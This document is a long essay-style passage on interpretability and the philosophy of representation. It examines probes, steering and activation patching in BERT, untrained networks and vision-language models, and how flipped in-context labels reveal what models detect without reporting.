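A single neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on where the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences from one collection of text often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another collection had a different one, although the model was unchanged. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem. The researchers attributed this to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the fact that an ordinary collection of text contains only a small part of the range of possible English sentences.

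The label a researcher gives a neuron can depend on which sentences they test. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 if a sentence is a question and by 3 if it mentions a place. In a collection made up entirely of questions, every sentence scores 2 or 5, and the top ones all mention places. In a travel guide where every sentence mentions a place, the scores are 3 and 5, and the top ones are all questions. A researcher with only the first collection would find a perfectly stable mapping and call it a place neuron, while one with only the travel guide would find an equally stable mapping and call it a question neuron.

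The neuron behaves consistently throughout, but the contrast class changes because here it depends on the researcher's choice of text. Testing on several collections helps, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, but the researcher still has to find one that separates the two properties.

### Detectors in untrained networks

Some units in a network with random weights respond selectively to faces, which suggests that a unit can detect faces without training having given it that role. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek and colleagues compared how units in an untrained model of the primate visual system responded to faces and to other objects. The face-selective units shared many characteristics with face-selective neurons in monkeys, and other units were selective for objects that weren't faces. The researchers then trained a classifier to read the face-selective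 units' activations, which allowed the otherwise untrained network to perform face-detection tasks.

Some results of this kind can be due to chance. If a layer has 40,000 units, and a unit with no real preference has a one in a thousand chance of passing the test for selectivity, about 40 will pass. Most of these would fail the test on new pictures. But random weights can also happen to match the shape of a face, and a unit with such weights will keep responding to faces in new pictures. It meets the stable-response criterion as a trained unit does, even though training gave it no function.

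Heap and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of transformers, the networks behind most current language models, with random ones and then applied sparse autoencoders to them. The features the autoencoders learned got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this as evidence that the scores can be high even on random structure. One likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so its activations retain much of the text's structure.

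Shi and colleagues cite a different control, in which researchers randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several measures. If both controls hold up, a good score is weak evidence that the network learned the feature or that the autoencoder found the direction the network uses. The description may still predict the activations accurately, but an accurate prediction does not show what the network learned in training.

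### Detectors as links in a chain

William Ramsey's objection to calling such units representations applies even when the mapping is perfect and training produced it. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he compares receptors, internal states that respond reliably to some condition, to the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and this correlation makes it useful for setting off the cartridge, yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. It is a causal relay between the trigger and the cartridge.

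A curve unit might be no different from the firing pin. Light from a wheel produces pixel values, which activate line units. These activate the curve unit, which helps to activate a circle unit. Someone could describe each step in terms of weights and activations without mentioning representation. Ramsey's challenge is to say what the word "represents" adds to this description. Pointing out that the unit correlates with curves, or that later units depend on it, doesn't meet the challenge, because similar relations hold between the trigger and the firing pin.

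His objection mostly doesn't apply to detection, since a thermostat can detect cold without representing it. But researchers often want to go further and explain a model's mistake by saying, for instance, that it represented a noun as a verb, which requires an account of representation.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* answers this sort of doubt most fully, because it gives a test for each part of the claim. Harding divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations h, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. She proposes that the pattern of activations represents a property Z if it carries information about Z, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent Z.

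The test for information is a probe that predicts Z accurately on inputs it was not trained on. This sets a minimum on the mutual information between Z and h, which is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and L is the probe's average error, both in bits. For example, if half of the sentences have a singular subject and half a plural one, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the probe's average error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

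To test whether a model uses information about a property Z, the researcher edits the activations so that probes for Z become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in the way one would expect from losing it. Harding discusses a model that has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. If the model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% before the edit, removing the information about number should move both towards 50%. If the edited model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has changed something other than number, because the verb is still singular.

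The test for misrepresentation uses inputs on which the model fails. Suppose BERT, after fine-tuning to judge grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should now be more likely to accept the sentence. If nothing changes, either the mistake has another cause or the edit missed the part of the network that produced it.

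The curve detectors meet only some of these criteria. The pictures and drawings are good evidence that the units carry information about curves. The outgoing weights suggest that the network uses this information, since later units for circles and spirals receive the signal, but none of the seven arguments involves removing the information and checking whether InceptionV1's labels get worse in the expected way. Nor do they include a test for misrepresentation, which could use mislabelled photographs in which a curve unit is active although there is no curve. If silencing the unit corrected the label, that would be a reason to say the unit had misrepresented the picture.

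The hardest requirement to meet is that an edit leave everything else unchanged, because researchers can't train a probe for every other property and the same activations often carry information about several properties. Harding treats her tests as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. She suggests comparing an edit with random edits of the same size, and accepts that when two properties are correlated strongly enough in training, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. There was a similar doubt about whether the toad was detecting food or small things moving lengthwise.

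The three conditions may not exclude the firing pin. Its movement carries information about the trigger, and the gun needs that movement to fire properly. If dropping the gun moves the pin, the gun fires though nobody pulled the trigger, and holding the pin still would have prevented that mistake. A critic like Ramsey could therefore say that relays pass all three tests. Harding doesn't offer her conditions as necessary and sufficient, and she has in mind complex tasks that can't be clearly explained without representations. A spring and a lever explain the gun well enough, but a list of BERT's weights doesn't explain why it rejected a sentence. On this view, the label "representation" is justified by how much it helps to explain, so it may suit a grammar model better than a simple curve unit.

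### How much the evidence allows researchers to claim

In two works from 2026, researchers try to match claims about the parts of a network to the evidence for them. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The table pairs the two schemes, though the match is approximate.

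| Claim about a direction said to stand for curves | Level in Shi and colleagues | Closest rung in Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The activations help to predict whether there is a curve | 1. Representation | association |
| A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature to within a stated error | 2. Accessibility | association |
| This is the network's own direction for curves, and not one of many that work | 3. Identification | counterfactual |
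| Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour | 4. Functional substitution | intervention |
| Changing the activity along this direction changes behaviour by the claimed route | 5. Causal deployment | intervention |
| An account based on it predicts the results of changes that it was not fitted to | 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | counterfactual |

Shi and colleagues use "representation" for their weakest claim, which covers only part of Harding's information condition. They also warn that each of their levels doesn't always imply the one before it. Their third level, identification, shows why. They define it as recovering the right directions from samples of activations. Joshi and colleagues put the claim that an autoencoder has found a unique set of concepts on their highest rung, because many different sets of directions can fit the same activations.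 For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis can find a separate direction for each.

Joshi and colleagues' main rule is that evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. In their example, a probe that predicts a language model's refusals from a layer's activations shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can claim a causal effect for the prompts tested, but she can't conclude that she has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

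Whether an experiment counts as an intervention depends on the question. Drawing a curve and recording a unit's activation is an intervention when testing what activates the unit, but it gives no evidence about how the unit affects the rest of the network. Automatic descriptions of learned features are weaker evidence still, because they are based on unaltered text. Steering intervenes on the network itself, and it helped show that the "coffee" feature in layer 29 concerned a string of letters.

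Steering can mislead because its results depend on the strength used. Ronge and colleagues amplified a learned feature described as "mentions of tennis" while the model completed "My favorite sport is". At a strength of 1, the answer changed from baseball to soccer, and the model wrote about tennis only at a strength of 2. A test at only the lower strength would have cast doubt on the description, even though the result at the higher strength seemed to confirm it.

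Counterfactual claims may be easier to test in networks than in most things scientists study. A doctor can't give the same patient a drug and also withhold it, but a researcher can run the same photograph through the same weights twice, once with a curve unit silenced. However, she can't easily know whether silencing the unit removed only the information about curves. Harding's tests have much the same problem, and a more exact causal vocabulary doesn't solve it.

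### Sensitivity without a detector

Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program suggests that a network can be sensitive to something without any part of it standing for that thing, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. The designer of a rival program remarked that the program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful description of how it played, but no part of the program stated that rule. The tendency came from many other instructions working together. Philosophers call this tacit representation, but Ramsey doubts that it is representation at all, since a system can have a tendency without containing anything that represents it.

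Visual systems may have tacit assumptions of this kind. Suppose that a network works out the shape of a bump from its shading and always treats light as coming from above. Its activations needn't represent this assumption, because it is built into the weights. The assumption is also the same for every picture, so a variable Z that stands for it has entropy H(Z) = 0. The mutual information between Z and the activations is therefore also 0, and a probe can't find the assumption. It is still a fact about the network, and a researcher could reveal it by testing the network on pictures lit from below.

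That example is only a weak challenge to the idea of a detector, because a detector has to respond to something that differs between inputs. A harder case is a feature that varies but that no single unit tracks. For example, two units might each respond to a different mark on a picture, with each mark present half the time and independently of the other. If F is the feature "exactly one mark is present", each unit is active in half of the pictures with F and half of those without it, so its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate for F is 0. A later layer can still compute F perfectly by checking whether exactly one of the two units is active. Olah and colleagues report finding circuits in InceptionV1 that perform this operation, known as XOR.

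A researcher who tested the units in the earlier layer one at a time would find no detector of F, and a linear probe on both units together would detect F no better than chance. Harding's account improves on a search for single units because she looks for information in the whole pattern of activations. But the restrictions she suggests for probes, which she treats as open to revision, include that they be linear. With that restriction, her test would also miss F at this layer, even though the network's final answer might depend completely on F.

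## Vision-language models that encode what they do not report

In the example of the two marks, a probe missed a feature on which the network's answer depended. In other cases, a probe finds a feature in a network's activations, but the network's answers hardly vary with it. These cases challenge the "only if" half of the stable-response criterion. If a system can detect something without reporting it, detection doesn't require a stable mapping from that thing to the system's answers. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text.

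### Three parts, and where a probe can read

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. An adapter converts these vectors into a form the language model can process. The language model then uses them and the question to write an answer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of connecting the vision encoder to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 insert the converted vectors into the prompt as if they were extra words. In LLaMA-3.2, certain layers of the language model retrieve information from them instead.

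A researcher can train a probe on the output of the encoder or adapter, or on any layer of the language model. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with the models' written answers. Each probe received the average of the vectors for the whole picture. The table shows the percentage correct in five of their comparisons.

| Model and task | Guessing | Probe on encoder | Probe on adapter | Written answers |
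|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, bird species | 6.6 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.6 |
| BLIP-2, counting one to four objects | 25 | 96.6 | 95.3 | 25.0 |
| InstructBLIP, counting one to four objects | 25 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, left, right, above or below | 25 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 74.0 |

A simple classifier could identify a dog's breed from the output of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder nine times in ten, but the full model named the breed correctly only one time in five. Chandhok and colleagues found that 0.17% of the examples used to train LLaVA-1.5 to follow instructions were about dog breeds. The language model therefore had little opportunity to learn which of the encoder's vectors go with which breed.

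BLIP-2 is an even clearer case. Its encoder contained the number of objects in an easily readable form, but its answers were no better than guesses. The criterion doesn't require correct labels, so BLIP-2 could still have passed by consistently giving the wrong number. But a probe on the language model's output was right only 26% of the time, so the output showed little sign of the count in any form. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the models' poor counting to the language model's limitations. The count was no easier to read from the encoder of InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 with extra training in following instructions, but InstructBLIP counted correctly 82% of the time.

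### What an answer can reveal about the state behind it

These results fit a general principle known as the data-processing inequality. Let F be a feature of the picture, R the model's answer, and H the model's internal state at some stage, such as the output of the adapter. (Here H is a state and not an entropy.) If R depends on F only through H, then

I(F; R) ≤ I(F; H),

where I is mutual information, as in Harding's test for information. The later stages of a model can lose or ignore what H contains about the picture, but they can't add to it.

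Suppose that half of a set of bananas are blue and half are yellow, so that the colour of each is worth one bit. If a probe reads the colour from H correctly 95% of the time, H contains at least

1 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.71 bits.

If the model's answers are right 60% of the time, and it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, the answers carry

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits.

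The answers then carry about 4% of the information that the probe found. The inequality allows this because it sets only a maximum for the information in the answers. A stable mapping from F to the answers therefore proves that H contained information about F, but H may contain that information even without such a mapping.

The inequality can also show that a probe has missed information. In the last row of the table, the written answers were much more accurate than either probe. If the four arrangements are equally common, answers that are right 74% of the time carry at least 0.76 bits about the arrangement. The adapter's output must contain at least that much, because the language model receives the picture only through the adapter. A probe that is right 49% of the time guarantees only 0.19 bits. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about how objects are arranged,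 but the probe probably did badly because averaging the vectors made it hard to tell which object was where.

### A blue banana

The most detailed study of this gap, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian et al., 2026), tested ten vision-language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour. A model asked the colour of a blue banana may answer "yellow" because it failed to pick up the blue, which the paper calls perceptual blindness, or because it picked up the blue but relied on what it had learned about bananas, which the paper calls arbitration failure.

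They first followed the two colours through the language model using a technique called the logit lens. At each layer, it applies the model's final output step to the state at the last position in the prompt, as if the model had to answer at that point, and gives every word a score. On average, the colour in the picture overtook the usual colour between 36% and 71% of the way through, depending on the model. They counted a picture as a success if the colour in the picture was still ahead at the last layer. The success rate ranged from 58% for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 to 96% for LLaVA-OneVision and the largest Qwen2-VL.

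They then compared successes with failures on two measures. The first was the distance between a model's internal states for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one, measured three-quarters of the way to the crossover. The second was how confidently a probe trained on an early layer picked out the altered property.

| Model | Distance, successes | Distance, failures | Probe confidence, successes | Probe confidence, failures |
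|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 44.0 | 45.8 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 31.0 | 30.5 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32.0 | 26.8 | 0.653 | 0.650 |

In six of the ten models, the distance did not differ significantly between successes and failures. In three of the other four, the distance was larger for failures, the opposite of what perceptual blindness would predict. The probe's confidence was almost the same for both groups in all seven smaller models.

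One problem with this comparison is that the distance reflects any difference between the two pictures, and changing an object's colour may change other things too. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on particular labels would better show whether a model encodes the property itself or something correlated with it. Their results are good evidence that the alteration changed the model's internal representations even in the cases where it failed, but weaker evidence that those representations encoded "blue".

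The second, more serious problem is that a failure in this comparison isn't necessarily a wrong answer. InternVL2 8B failed on 42% of the pictures by the last-layer scores, but in a later experiment on 293 of the pictures its starting accuracy was 83.6%, which implies about 16% wrong answers. For InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the word for the colour in the picture ranked between 69th and 559th among possible next words. The most likely next word was therefore probably the start of a sentence such as "The banana is", not a colour. Comparing the scores for "blue" and "yellow" at that point gives only weak evidence of how the sentence will end. If many of the failures ended in the right answer, it is not surprising that the models encoded the colour as well in the failures as in the successes.

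The same definition weakens another finding. Across the seven smaller models, the success rate correlated strongly with the final gap between the two scores (0.85) but only weakly with the strength of encoding (0.20). A strong correlation with the final gap was to be expected, because a success is defined as a picture with a positive final gap.

### Replacing the banana inside the model

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also intervened on the models' activations, using a method called activation patching. They ran a model on the yellow banana, recorded its activations at one layer, and inserted them into a run on the blue banana. They tried this on nine models with 100 pictures each.

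| States replaced | Answers that changed from the picture's colour to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60% to 84% |
| Picture positions only | 51% to 84% |
| Text positions only | 0% to 2% |
| Last position only | 0% to 1% |

The first row shows less than it seems to, because everything after a given layer depends on the states at that layer. A model whose states there have all been replaced must therefore begin its answer as it would for the yellow banana. None of the 900 answers changed towards the colour in the picture, which was also predictable, because states recorded from a yellow banana were very unlikely to make a model say "blue".

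The other rows show that at this depth the colour is still stored mainly at the picture positions, and that the answer depends on it. In Qwen2-VL 7B, replacing only the picture positions changed 57 answers, compared with 82 when all positions were replaced, so some of the information had probably already moved to the text. But an answer can change from "blue" to "yellow" only if it was "blue" before patching, so the results show that models use the colour when they answer correctly. The claim about arbitration is about the cases in which they answer incorrectly.

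In a third experiment, which bears directly on those cases, the researchers averaged a model's states over many altered pictures, subtracted the average for the ordinary versions, and added the difference to the states at an early layer. This corrected 11 of Qwen2-VL 7B's roughly 34 wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. A second version of the experiment instead adjusted learned features from a sparse autoencoder. It raised InternVL2 8B's accuracy from 83.6% to 87.4%, correcting 14 of about 48 wrong answers and making 3 right answers wrong.

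This is probably the best evidence in the study that a model can encode a colour it doesn't report. The added difference is an average over objects of many colours, so it can't supply the colour of a particular banana. If adding it changes the answer from "yellow" to "blue", the blue must have come from the model's own states. A random disturbance would also be unlikely to correct more answers than it spoiled, since there were far more right answers to spoil. But the figures are for the best of five layers, so they somewhat overstate the effect. Most of the wrong answers also remained wrong, and some of those may be cases of perceptual blindness.

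The stable-response criterion is about rates, so even a clear arbitration failure on one picture would not contradict it. A model that outputs "blue" for 84% of blue objects and seldom for others has a difference of about 0.8 between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate, so it passes. The criterion doesn't determine whether the model detected the blue of a particular banana that it labelled yellow. BLIP-2's counting challenges the criterion more directly, because the whole mapping is missing in that case.

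### A change that every encoder separates

Researchers can also look for unused information by removing something from a picture and checking whether the answer changes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used software to find the part of the picture that a question was about, and blurred it. If the question was whether there was a spoon, for example, the software looked for a spoon. Zhang's Visual Sensitivity Index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the next word before and after blurring:

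VSI = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where p(w) is the probability of word w with the clean picture and q(w) is its probability with the blurred one. The index is 0 if nothing changes. If blurring lowers "yes" from 60% to 50% and raises "no" from 40% to 50%, it is about 0.02.

Zhang called a sample insensitive if its index was below 0.05. Across six models and three question sets, between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive. The models still depended on the picture as a whole. In a test of 200 samples with Qwen3-VL-8B, 42% were insensitive to blurring the relevant region of the picture, but only 6% were insensitive to blurring all of it.

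Zhang then took 83 samples to which Qwen3-VL was insensitive and trained probes on each model's encoder to tell the clean pictures from the blurred ones. The probes worked on all six encoders, but the models' most probable next word seldom changed. The third column of the table gives the probe's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. The last column also limits the same difference for the answers, because if the answer changes for only 2.4% of samples, no answer can be more than 2.4 percentage points more common for clean pictures than for blurred ones.

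| Model | Probe accuracy | Probe difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 0.53 | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1% | 0.48 | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2% | 0.44 | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9% | 0.58 | 10.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3% | 0.51 | 8.4% |

Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of at least 0.65 for every model. This overstates the gap, because a probe at chance is still right 50% of the time, whereas the baseline for changed answers is 0%. The gap is still large, at least 0.38, when measured by the differences in the table. With δ at 0.3, every encoder meets the criterion for detecting the blur, but no model meets it through its answers.

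Qwen3-VL's figure is low partly because Zhang chose the samples on which its output had changed least. The other five models are a fairer test. They tended to be insensitive to the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models.

The study provides limited evidence about necessity because of the feature it tested. The probes detect blurring, but the questions were about other things, such as spoons. A good model should still answer "yes" if a blurred spoon is recognisable, and "no" if the picture has no spoon, whatever the software blurred. Answers that were insensitive to the blurring were mostly right. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of samples where it was least sensitive, and on none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. On MMVP, which tests basic visual properties, it was wrong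 on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive. A researcher would have to ask a model about the blur to find out whether the model can report it.

Faulty outputs may also have inflated some of the figures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a meaningless string on two-thirds of the POPE questions. Zhang excluded these outputs from the accuracy figures but not from the count of insensitive samples.

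The strongest examples are 11 samples that three models all answered wrongly and confidently, with little or no change when the relevant region was blurred. Some show plainly visible objects that the models reported as absent. The unchanged answers are much harder to defend in these cases. But the probes show only that the encoders registered the blur, not that they registered the object.

### Missing from the encoder, or present and unused

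Charts allow a cleaner test, because a probe can target exactly what the model is asked about. Tartaglini and colleagues generated 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, each point with its own combination of shape and colour. They trained probes to read the coordinates of particular points, such as the red square, and tested them on combinations of x and y absent from the training plots, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising positions. In all three models, probes on the encoder got every position right.

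The answers were much worse in two of the models. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy at listing the coordinates of every point fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 60% to 20%. Both did better on most of the basic tasks when given the correct coordinates, so much of the difficulty lay in reading the coordinates from the picture. InternVL3 listed nearly all the coordinates correctly, but none of the three models ever gave the right count for a plot with 16 points.

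Tartaglini and colleagues locate the main bottleneck at the point where the encoder passes its output to the language model. Consistent with this, probe accuracy in LLaVA-OneVision dropped sharply inside the language model and did not recover. The drop could also occur without any loss of information, because a linear probe can fail when the language model has put the coordinates into a more complicated form.

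*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested mainly Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five lettered shapes joined by arrows. The model did well on simple properties, naming an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time. But it was right only 53.9% of the time about whether the arrow between A and B pointed forwards or backwards, where guessing would score 50%. Probes on individual patches in the encoder could hardly read the direction either, so this seems at first to be the opposite kind of case, in which the encoder lacks the information.

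However, the probes did better inside the language model, at the words of the question that named the two shapes. The language model receives information about the diagram only through the encoder, so by the inequality the encoder's output must have contained the direction. It was probably spread over several patches, since finding the direction of an arrow from A to B requires locating A, B and the arrowhead. The language model seems to have combined these pieces once the question identified the relevant shapes, and then made little use of the result. A failed probe on single patches is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lacks a feature. Better evidence would be two pictures that differ in the feature but produce almost the same vectors. Zhang describes the picture pairs in MMVP as examples of this for CLIP.

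The strength of the signal for direction is less certain. Yoshida and colleagues count a feature as decodable if a probe beats guessing at some position, and for the encoder they report the result from the best position in each layer. The best of many probes will beat guessing by luck. If 100 independent probes each chose between two directions at random for 200 diagrams, the best would be right about 59% of the time.

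### Has the probe learned the task itself?

All these results depend on probes, which are trained for their tasks. The dog-breed probe was trained on labelled photographs of the breeds in the test, whereas LLaVA-1.5 answered without such training. This difference could partly explain the gap between them. If so, the probe's accuracy may be better evidence of what could be learned from the encoder than of what the model already detects.

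The inequality makes this worry more pressing, because an encoder can't contain more information about the banana's colour than the picture's pixels do. Detection must require more than information, or the picture file itself would detect everything in the picture. An encoder puts the information into a form from which a simple classifier can extract the feature. The evidence for detection is therefore only as good as the check that the encoder, and not the classifier, did most of the processing needed to extract the feature.

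One such check is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 for probes on language. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same in training and testing, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. A probe that does much better on the real task than on the control is less likely to have succeeded by memorising. Chandhok and colleagues used a simpler version, shuffling the pictures' labels. This guards against some errors, but no probe could predict randomly shuffled labels for new pictures, so failure on this control can't show how much of the real task the probe itself learned.

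Another check is to train the same probe on an encoder with random weights. If the probe could name dog breeds almost as well from the random encoder, the 92% in the table would be weak evidence that the encoder had learned to distinguish breeds during training. This could happen with simple features, since Baek and colleagues' untrained network contained units from which a classifier could detect faces. It seems much less likely with dog breeds, but the test is still needed to find out.

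Probes can take shortcuts, as image classifiers do. In a pilot experiment, Yoshida and colleagues found probes that were almost perfect on certain patches because they output whatever colour was in the patch, whether or not it belonged to shape A. The researchers then added training diagrams without shape A, labelled "absent". The shortcut stopped working because the probes now had to detect the shape before giving its colour.

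None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe finds, which is one of Harding's conditions for representation. Yoshida and colleagues tested for such use by replacing the states at positions where the probes did well with an uninformative average, and comparing the effect with that of replacing the same number of random positions. They found that Qwen3-VL clearly uses the signals for node shape and arrow colour. In a late encoder layer, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy on node shape by 55.7 percentage points more than the random replacement did, and on arrow colour by 32.9 points more.

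For the direction of an arrow, the difference was never more than 2 points either way. But the model was right only 53.9% of the time before the signal was removed, so removing it could lower accuracy by only about 4 points. This is a general problem for the case against necessity. The best counterexamples are features that a model encodes but doesn't report, and removing information about those features can hardly make the answers worse. Adding information or changing its strength, as in the steering experiments with bananas, is more promising because the answers have room to improve.

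### Is it the encoder that detects, or the whole model?

A defender of the criterion can accept all these results and say that they involve two systems, the encoder and the whole model. The encoder's responses are its activations. If R is "the activation along the probe's direction is above some value", BLIP-2's encoder responds stably to the number of objects and so detects it. BLIP-2 as a whole does not detect the number when R is its written answer, because that response is not stable. On this view, detection still requires a stable response, and the mistake is to look for the encoder's response in the language model's output.

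This reply saves the "only if" half by making it untestable. If any internal state can count as a response, then any system that contains readable information about a feature also has a response that maps onto that feature, so any experiment that showed detection would also show a stable mapping. The claim that a mapping is necessary is substantial only if R is restricted in advance, for instance to answers. With that restriction, the claim leads to a sensible result for BLIP-2 as a whole but the wrong one for its encoder.

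A vision-language model that encodes something it does not report can be compared to a smoke alarm with a disconnected siren. When smoke enters the chamber, the current in the sensor changes, but the alarm makes no sound. Most people would say that the sensor detected the smoke and the alarm failed to report it, because the sensor's current is there to indicate smoke and keeps that function when a wire comes loose. Detection in this sense requires a state that carries information and has the function of carrying it, but the rest of the system doesn't have to use that state every time.

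The banana's colour plausibly passes this test. Patching shows that the models' answers usually depend on the colour stored at the image positions, so those states have a role even when the answer is wrong. Dog breeds in LLaVA-1.5 may also pass, because its encoder comes from CLIP, and distinguishing breeds would have helped CLIP match pictures with captions. The direction of arrows in Qwen3-VL is more doubtful. There is little evidence that any later part of the model uses this information, so the model may encode the direction without detecting it.

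Whether to assess the whole model or just its encoder depends on what someone wants to know. A vet who uses LLaVA-1.5 to identify dogs needs good answers, and an encoder that separates the breeds doesn't help her if the answers don't reflect it. An engineer who wants to improve the model needs to know that a better encoder would probably make little difference. "The model can't tell a beagle from a basset hound" accurately describes the answers the vet can get, but it could mislead the engineer into working on the encoder.

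### Right answers that don't depend on the object

The mapping can also be present when a model's visual part has failed or played no role. A model might misread every point in a scatter plot as one unit too high and still name the lowest point correctly. It might also reply that a man is on a chair because that is the usual arrangement, without using the picture.

The simplest check is to remove the picture. Chandhok and colleagues did this by putting some of their questions to Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5.

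| Task | Guessing | Vicuna, no picture | LLaVA-1.5 7B, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 6.6% | 8.7% | 90.2% |
| Bird species | 6.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% |
| Dog breeds | 6.6% | 11.6% | 19.9% |
| Spatial arrangement | 25.0% | 25.6% | 63.0% |

On everyday objects, nearly all of LLaVA-1.5's success depended on the picture. On dog breeds, LLaVA-1.5 beat guessing by 13 points, but Vicuna beat it by 5 without the picture, perhaps because the breeds it named more often were also more common in the test. LLaVA-1.5 may therefore have been even worse at reporting what its encoder contained than its score of 19.9% suggests.

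A model can pass this check and still not respond to the object. In another experiment, Chandhok and colleagues replaced the object in a photograph with its silhouette. InstructBLIP named the object correctly in 60.0% of the original photographs, 41.7% of those with a silhouette against the original background, and 19.4% of those with a silhouette against plain white. Many of its correct answers about the silhouettes therefore depended on the background. Removing the whole picture would have removed the background too, so it would not have revealed that the model could answer correctly without a clear view of the object.

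## Language models whose answers change with the prompt

Changing the prompt can reverse a language model's answers while its weights and the inputs it classifies stay the same. Suppose a researcher shows a model several film reviews, with every favourable one labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", and then asks it to label new reviews. If the model follows these flipped labels, its accuracy against the true labels falls far below chance. But it must still be telling the two kinds of review apart, because otherwise it couldn't consistently swap their labels.

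Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this experiment on several families of models from OpenAI and Google. Each prompt contained 16 examples of each class, and the researchers averaged accuracy over six tasks with two possible answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when the researchers flipped every label. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models. It fell only to about the level of guessing for the GPT-3 models, and hardly changed for small models in general. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges with scale. All of these models are now several generations old.

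### Do small models follow flipped labels?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using at most eight examples. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models on short film reviews, scored against the true labels.

| Model | Eight correct examples | One flipped example | Eight flipped examples |
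|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't flip their labels, mainly because a measure called the semantic override rate was exactly zero for every model. The rate could only be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and the two always differ. The base version of Llama gave the flipped label about 63% of the time, well above guessing.

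Scores near 50% are hard to interpret. Each test review came with its own sample of examples, so a model might have told the reviews apart every time but followed the flipped labels for only half of the samples. It might also have stopped responding to the reviews' sentiment. If the prompts are pooled, the score on the stable-response criterion is about 0 in both cases, and only analysing each prompt separately could distinguish them.

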